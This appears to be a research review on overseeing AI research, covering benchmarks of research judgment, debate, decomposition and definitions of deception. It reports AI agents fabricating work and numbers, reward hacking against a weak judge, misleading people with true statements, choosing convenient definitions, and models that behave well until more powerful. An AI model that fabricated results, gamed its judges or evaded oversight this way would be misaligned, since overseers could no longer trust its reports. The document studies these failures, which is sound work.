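The researchers' first judgments of these proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues combined discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion without the filter did not help. The 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

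Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify the causes of disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, or not knowing about earlier work. More time and clearer writing could remove many of these. Careful readers could still disagree because they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise (23% of disagreements), or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%).

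For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher with strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts chose the same proposal 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Because the test included only pairs with a clear preference, 77% overstates how often experts agree about proposals in general.

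Some of the models' mistakes arose because they focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

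A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Both scores might rise under better conditions. Fable 5's score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, which could be bad luck with only 92 pairs. A model that reliably scored below 50% would tend to prefer what the experts reject, and the test couldn't show whether the model or the experts were right.

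### Open-ended projects and projects with a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to have an AI agent carry out a whole research project, not just choose between proposals. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

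The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas similar to the human researchers' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent in the other project tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "proof by example".

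AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. But they admit that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Some evidence about newer models comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

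AI systems have done much better on projects with a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In Carlsmith's terms, this was alignment research that consisted of raising a number. Human researchers chose the measure of success, a program scored each attempt by how well the trained model performed, and the agents beat the human experts.

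A score can help even when the work requires judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had AI models design experiments for eight open-ended tasks in AI research, while a separate program wrote the code and reported the results. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the data are compatible with any factor from 1.15 to 4.37. These tasks gave the models the problem and a way to see whether each experiment had helped, whereas TASTE requires judging which problem is worth working on, with no result to learn from.

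These experiments fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI systems will automate measurable work first. They support the next step in his plan less, because Kirgis and colleagues' two projects were experimental science and the agents failed at the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Part of the gap may also come from the measurements, since a low score on TASTE can mean either that a model has poor judgment or that the experts' preferences are a poor guide.

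### What agreement with experts can establish

An agreement rate means little without the rate expected by chance. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. They therefore agreed on about three quarters, which is close to the 77% in TASTE. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5%, because both would reject most papers. The overall rate also doesn't show a serious disagreement about the best work, since a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

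Disagreement limits how accurate experts can be. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts choose the same one 77% of the time. In the other 23% of pairs, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 77% plus half of 23%, which is 88.5%.

Agreement sets no comparable lower limit on accuracy, because two experts who choose the same proposal may both be wrong. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be far lower, as it was when Italian geometers accepted several wrong proofs of one theorem. All ten researchers in TASTE came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may well share assumptions about which research is valuable.

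The same problem affects tests based on what a whole field does. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This shows that they can't yet anticipate what researchers will do, but a field can follow a fashion, and a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good.

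If experts who haven't talked to each other reliably prefer the same proposals, their preferences reflect more than noise. A model that could predict those preferences could replace some of the feedback that researchers now give one another. It would be faster than the experts but no more reliable.

The test becomes less informative as models improve. If the labels in TASTE are right 87% of the time, a model that always chose the better proposal would score only 87%, and a model that learned to copy the experts' mistakes could score higher. Baig and colleagues recommend using TASTE mainly to evaluate training methods and keeping its pairs out of the training data. That prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing the method that best reproduces the experts' shared mistakes.

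## How overseers could judge AI work while the criteria are open

Suppose an AI system doing alignment research proposes a formal definition of deception in language models and proves that a training method rules out deception, so defined. Researchers have no agreed definition to compare with the new one, so an overseer deciding whether to rely on the method needs a way to judge the definition as well as the proof.

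### A definition of deception and a theorem about it

A simple version shows the problem. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to produce an estimate b, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the model treats a statement as true. The AI system proposes that a model deceives when it makes a statement for which b is below ½. It then gives a training method that penalises every such statement, and proves that if the penalty is zero on every possible input, the trained model never deceives.

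The proof takes two lines. If the model deceived on some input, it would have made a statement with b below ½, so the penalty on that input would not be zero. A real proposal would be much longer, but a proof assistant would likewise establish that the theorem follows from the definitions.

It would not settle whether training brings the penalty to zero on inputs not included in training, though experiments can give evidence about that. Testing whether b measures what the model believes is harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models often treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

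The overseer can test the definition itself with counterexamples, and other definitions help find them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the claim although it is false, and S does not believe it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. In the first three cases in the table, the model is assumed to act deliberately.

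| Case | The AI system's definition | Ward and colleagues | *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model says "all tests passed", knowing that one failed, and the user believes it | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| The same, but the user doesn't believe it | Deception | Not deception | Deception |
| The model skips a test it expects to fail and says "every test I ran passed", and the user concludes that the program works | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
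| The model says something false while playing a character in a story the user asked for | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |

The skipped test is a serious counterexample. A model could learn to mislead people using only true statements, and the theorem would still hold.

The second case calls for judgment. Someone measuring harm to users might ignore failed attempts, but someone deciding whether to trust the model should count them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar point about Park and colleagues' broad definition of deception, which is systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. That definition can help classify risks, but it is too coarse to explain why a model misled someone.

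### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

If the overseer had written down these four cases and the right answer to each before the AI system began, nobody could later explain away the skipped test. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to open scientific problems. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions each had to meet to succeed. An AI model turned the conditions into a detailed checklist. The scientists then made 112 edits to it, which the paper lists.

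Nine AI agents each wrote all 15 follow-ups, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. About half of the problems were exploratory and had no single score to improve, so the approach isn't limited to research that tries to raise a score. But the conditions are only necessary, so a paper could meet them all and still be poor science.

The history of calculus gives overseers a reason not to fix criteria permanently. If Weierstrass's followers had permanently required proofs in calculus to use only inequalities between ordinary numbers, that rule would have excluded Robinson's infinitesimals in the 1960s, although they were rigorous. A rule about the aim, such as "every object must have exact and consistent rules", would have rejected the old infinitesimals and admitted Robinson's. Overseers should therefore try to state what a result must achieve and leave the means open, though aims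 and means are much easier to tell apart in hindsight.

When a criterion has to change, overseers could make the change visible by logging the old and new wording, the case that prompted the change, and every earlier verdict it reverses. This proposal is an inference from the history of Euler's formula. Each condition that Jonquières put on polyhedra looks reasonable on its own, but someone reading a list of them would see that each one removed a counterexample and did little else.

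The log should also record which model did the judging. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing an AI judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. One of the better judges they tested, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers.

### Asking what a new definition gains

After learning about the skipped test, the AI system might add a clause to its definition, such as "or omits a failed test from a report". The new definition would cover that case but not a report that leaves out a failed safety inspection. The system could instead keep its original definition and declare that true statements are never deceptive, which would be monster-barring.

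A better revision would explain why the original definition failed. That definition compares the model's statement with the model's belief and ignores what the user comes to believe. The system could instead define deception as saying things that push the user towards something the model considers false. This covers the skipped test, the failed inspection and a misleading graph, and it excludes the story. The old proof no longer holds, because penalizing individual statements doesn't rule out deception under the new definition. That is some evidence that the system didn't choose the new definition to save the theorem.

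Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on AI research. It is inferred from the polyhedra case, where the better definitions covered more solids, helped in other proofs and explained why the old theorem failed. The procedure would have misjudged the definition "a polyhedron is a surface", which at first did little more than exclude the hollow cube but later became the natural definition. An overseer can hold off relying on such a definition but should let other researchers keep working with it.

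### Looking for independent definitions that agree

An overseer could also ask several people or AI systems to define deception separately and check whether their definitions classify new cases the same way. This test comes from the history of computability, where agreement between definitions was sometimes a good guide and sometimes not. Church's definition agreed with the recursive functions, which pointed to the right answer, though it didn't persuade Gödel. But the primitive recursive functions also had matching descriptions, and these would have misled anyone who relied on them as a definition of computability.

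Agreement among AI models trained on much the same text is even weaker evidence. For example, Ward and colleagues based their definition on work by the philosophers Carson and Mahon, and ten models trained on that work may produce similar definitions for that reason alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the shared rate is

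p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both judges. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share only to about 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations with one kind of probe, testing 15 models on claims with known answers. The higher correlation was for two models from the same family, and the lower was for models from different families. Mixing families reduced the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe, but with another kind the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false.

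More capable models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% of the time with a majority vote of five.

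Some evidence is more encouraging. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, a model of the same size from another family checked answers as well as a much stronger model did. But a stronger checker did help on another set of factual questions.

Overseers can find some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Two models that each accept both claims must share an error. An overseer could ask whether a transcript is deceptive and, separately, whether it is honest. But models that consistently apply the same wrong idea of deception would pass this test.

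Agreement between definitions is stronger evidence when they are based on different kinds of data. One could start from a model's internal activity, another from its behaviour when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking, and a third from users who later learn the facts and say whether they feel misled. Errors in these definitions would at least have different causes. Even then, the overseer would want an analysis like Turing's, which broke the claim into small premises that people could examine separately.

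### Labelling what has no proof

Jaffe and Quinn's proposal that mathematicians label speculative work applies directly to the AI system's report. "The trained model never meets the definition if the penalty is zero everywhere" is a theorem. "The penalty stays near zero on new inputs" is an experimental claim. "The probe measures belief" is an assumption with some evidence, and "the definition covers the deception that matters" is a conjecture. Without the labels, someone summarizing the report could reduce all four to "we have proved that the model does not deceive".

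Labels are only as reliable as the people or systems that apply them. Enriques called his incomplete proof of 1936 fully rigorous, and Severi presented false claims as theorems. Requiring expert consensus might not have stopped Severi, because his colleagues in Italy would probably have accepted his claims. Strict labelling can also undervalue good work. Kolmogorov's 1954 announcement would have counted as a conjecture at the time, although its main ideas were right.

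AI agents also label their own work unreliably. In Lee and colleagues' study, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its records. Each label should therefore point to something another person or program can inspect, such as a Lean file for a theorem or the original logs for an experiment.

### Debate

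None of these procedures helps much if the overseer can't follow the argument. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the best known of these methods, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is closer than debate to the ordinary situation, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

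In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They also used AI judges weaker than the debaters.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
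|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

Debate helped people in both studies. But each question in Carro and colleagues' study had two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The starting figure was low partly because they arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Sonnet 4's fall after debate could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight given to confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study.

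Further discussion among AI judges sometimes did harm. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view gave it up 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong views more often than correct ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. With three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. With the other two, it made no measurable difference.

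Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. In one pairing where debate didn't work, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 31% with one. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals, so an overseer could start with one independent critique, which takes less work than a full debate.

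A cooperative version of debate may suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement together. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%.

Google DeepMind researchers have also used debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers.

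The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues could see this because they knew the right answers.

In the deception example, a critic could point out the skipped test, and a judge could confirm that the definition misses it. But if the debaters then argued over whether statements in a story should count as deception, the judge would have no answer to check their arguments against. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and Elasky and colleagues say that transfer to fuzzier tasks is only a hypothesis. Both sides of a debate can also be wrong. In 1942 Enriques and Severi each published a faulty proof of the same theorem, and a judge told to choose the better one could have endorsed an error.

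### Breaking a judgment into parts

Another approach, decomposition, is to split a hard question into easier ones, have people or AI systems answer them, and combine the answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on questions that were difficult for a model. The model split each question into about nine parts on average, sent people the parts it was unsure of (about a fifth), and then combined all the answers.

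The method raised people's accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on a very hard general exam. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception.

Xu and colleagues attribute the result on deception to the questions the model gave people. When a conversation was about gardening, the questions covered whether the gardening advice was right but never whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was the question that mattered. The study was small, with 122 questions in the final comparison, and the participants were not experts. But an overseer could easily make the same mistake by checking every line of the AI system's proof and never asking whether the definition is any good.

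Good instructions could prevent that mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues raise two difficulties that would remain. First, some of the parts will still require judgment, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one. Decomposition still helps if these parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment. Second, the answers will be probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also describes it as an open question which tasks can usefully be split up without losing sight of what the overseer wanted to know.

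Within the deception question, whether the definition misses any important case is especially hard to split into smaller questions. People can check each case on a list, but doing so won't reveal cases nobody has thought of.

### Testing the judges

Before relying on a judge, human or AI, an overseer could test it on research where the answer is known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such tests. One is research people finished after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read the outcome. The other is tasks that experts can judge but the judges being tested can't. These would show how much closer a method such as debate brings non-experts to the experts' verdict.

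In the deception example, the overseer could collect published definitions whose flaws researchers discovered only after the model was trained. A judge that finds many of these flaws deserves more trust when it finds nothing wrong with a new definition, but it could still miss a flaw unlike any that people have noticed.

Recently finished research can later turn out to be wrong. Anyone who doubted Cauchy's theorem about continuous sums would have lost marks on a test written in 1825, as would anyone who raised Simpson's later objection to Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem on a test written in 1995. Errors in older results have had more time to surface, but current models' training data usually covers those results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data for some experiments, which makes more finished research available. But what those experiments show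 may not hold for stronger models.

On mathematical questions, overseers can test a judge with conjectures recently settled by formal proof. If a proof checked in Lean settled a conjecture last month, the answer is reliable and models trained before then can't have read it. But this only tests judgment on questions with clear criteria, and a judge that is excellent at predicting which conjectures are true may have no particular skill at deciding what counts as deception.

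### Who may change the criteria

So far the AI system has proposed the definition and the overseer has judged it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that research agents will eventually create their own measures of alignment and then try to score well on them. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect all the later research that relied on it. In the deception example, the system could make its theorem true by choosing a convenient definition, as Baltzer did with Euler's formula. It could do this without intending to deceive. If training rewards the system for proving that models are safe, it will tend to choose definitions that make the proof easy.

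People face the same temptation. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduced a measure of deception called belief misalignment and showed that it matched human judgments better than four earlier measures. The researchers then trained models to score better on it and reported a significant fall in deception. The comparison with human judgments is valuable independent evidence, but the measure may match those judgments less well after training, so people would have to judge the trained models again.

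The conflict can also arise in the grading. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of 15 papers. This may be because it was the most careful of the nine agents. Lee and colleagues analysed how reliable and consistent their judge was, but a second grader from another developer would make the ranking easier to trust.

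An AI system could be allowed to propose changes to its criteria but not to approve them. This rule, again an inference from the history, is more workable than forbidding authors to revise their criteria. Cauchy revised his own theorem in 1853, and the person or system that knows a proof best is often the first to see what it needs. Someone who gains nothing from a good score would decide on each change, ideally before learning how it would affect the system's latest results. The overseer would then score earlier work by both the old and the new definition, and keep some test cases hidden from the system.

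The approver also needs the power to refuse. Formal separation may not be enough, as Severi's case in Italy shows, because many of the people who could have objected to his claims depended on him. A safety team is similarly dependent when it reports to the managers responsible for a product launch.

### Where the comparison with mathematics fails

Mathematicians could be wrong for a long time without doing much harm. Severi's claim about zero-cycles stood for 34 years before Mumford refuted it, and the error mostly wasted effort. But if an overseer wrongly accepts the AI system's definition and a company releases a dangerous model because of it, the harm may be irreversible. Some of the best evidence about a definition, such as its usefulness in other proofs, can take decades to appear, and an overseer may have only weeks to judge it.

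Some judgments in AI safety can still be reversed. Researchers who use the new definition to choose their next experiment can drop it a week later, so they can accept it for that purpose on fairly weak evidence and ask for much more before anyone cites it as a reason to release a model. A company can also create chances to correct mistakes by releasing a model to a few users first or limiting what it can do. That works only if failures appear early and while they are still harmless, but a model that behaves well until it has more power would not fail that early.

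Caution has drawbacks too. Mathematicians lost little by rejecting infinitesimals for decades, because Weierstrass's methods gave them the same results. But if an overseer rejects a sound safety method, an AI company may rely on a worse one when it releases its model.

Another difference is that a polyhedron stays the same however mathematicians define it, whereas a model changes when developers train it to satisfy a definition. In the deception example, the penalty can fall either because the model has stopped saying things it believes to be false or because its internal activity has changed so that b no longer reflects what it believes. A search for counterexamples before training would not reveal the second change, so the overseer would have to search again afterwards, using a test that was not used in training.

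Nineteenth-century mathematicians took decades to find the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula. Overseers can now use AI systems to generate and check thousands of possible counterexamples in a day. This could help them find errors much faster, provided that someone can recognise a counterexample.

### Extending concepts as people would on reflection

An AI system may eventually have to decide whether something is deceptive in a situation that no overseer understands. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that such a system should extend human concepts to new cases in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. Philosophers already do something similar when they propose an account of a concept such as knowledge, test it on unusual cases, and adjust both the account and their intuitions until the two fit together. Carlsmith compares this with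 a model's need to generalise beyond its training data.

He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because he suspects that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer. For example, people could extend the same moral values in different ways and reach different conclusions about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. They may still care whether an AI system extends those values as they would. He divides the problem into capability (whether the system can reason as people would on reflection) and disposition (whether it does). He expects advanced systems to become capable eventually, so he worries mainly about disposition.

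Carlsmith doesn't think humanity has to solve philosophy before building advanced AI. Many philosophical mistakes are survivable, and nobody needs a subtle theory to recognise that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He would first build systems that reliably avoid such behaviour, then use them to help with harder concepts.

Manipulation is his main example of a concept that may not be able to wait, because the systems that help with this research could already be influencing the researchers. A system could often ask people whether they consider something manipulative, but there may be no time, or the situation may be too complicated to explain. The system may also know that people will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so its choice of wording decides the answer. He thinks honesty raises similar problems, which would include choosing a definition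 of deception.

His practical suggestions include collecting good examples of people extending concepts in real situations, improving scalable oversight, and studying in a contained setting how AI systems change their views when they reflect. He admits that evaluation may be harder here than in other conceptual research, because researchers can eventually check a forecast against the facts but never get that kind of feedback in ethics.

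One objection is that people might disagree even after reflection. Carlsmith accepts this and leaves open whose reflection should count, comparing it to the question of whose values an AI system should follow. An overseer who has to approve one definition of deception can't leave that question open. Relying on reflection also risks circularity, because an AI system that helps people reflect can influence what they endorse.

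The history of computability suggests a further difficulty, which is that a wrong claim about what experts would accept on reflection can sound as plausible as a right one. In the mid-1930s, an AI system that defended Church's definition by saying that Gödel would come to accept it would have been right, but one that said the same about the primitive recursive functions would have been wrong. An argument like Turing's distinguished the two claims, and people could check its steps for themselves. In the cases that worry Carlsmith most, people may not be able to follow such an argument.
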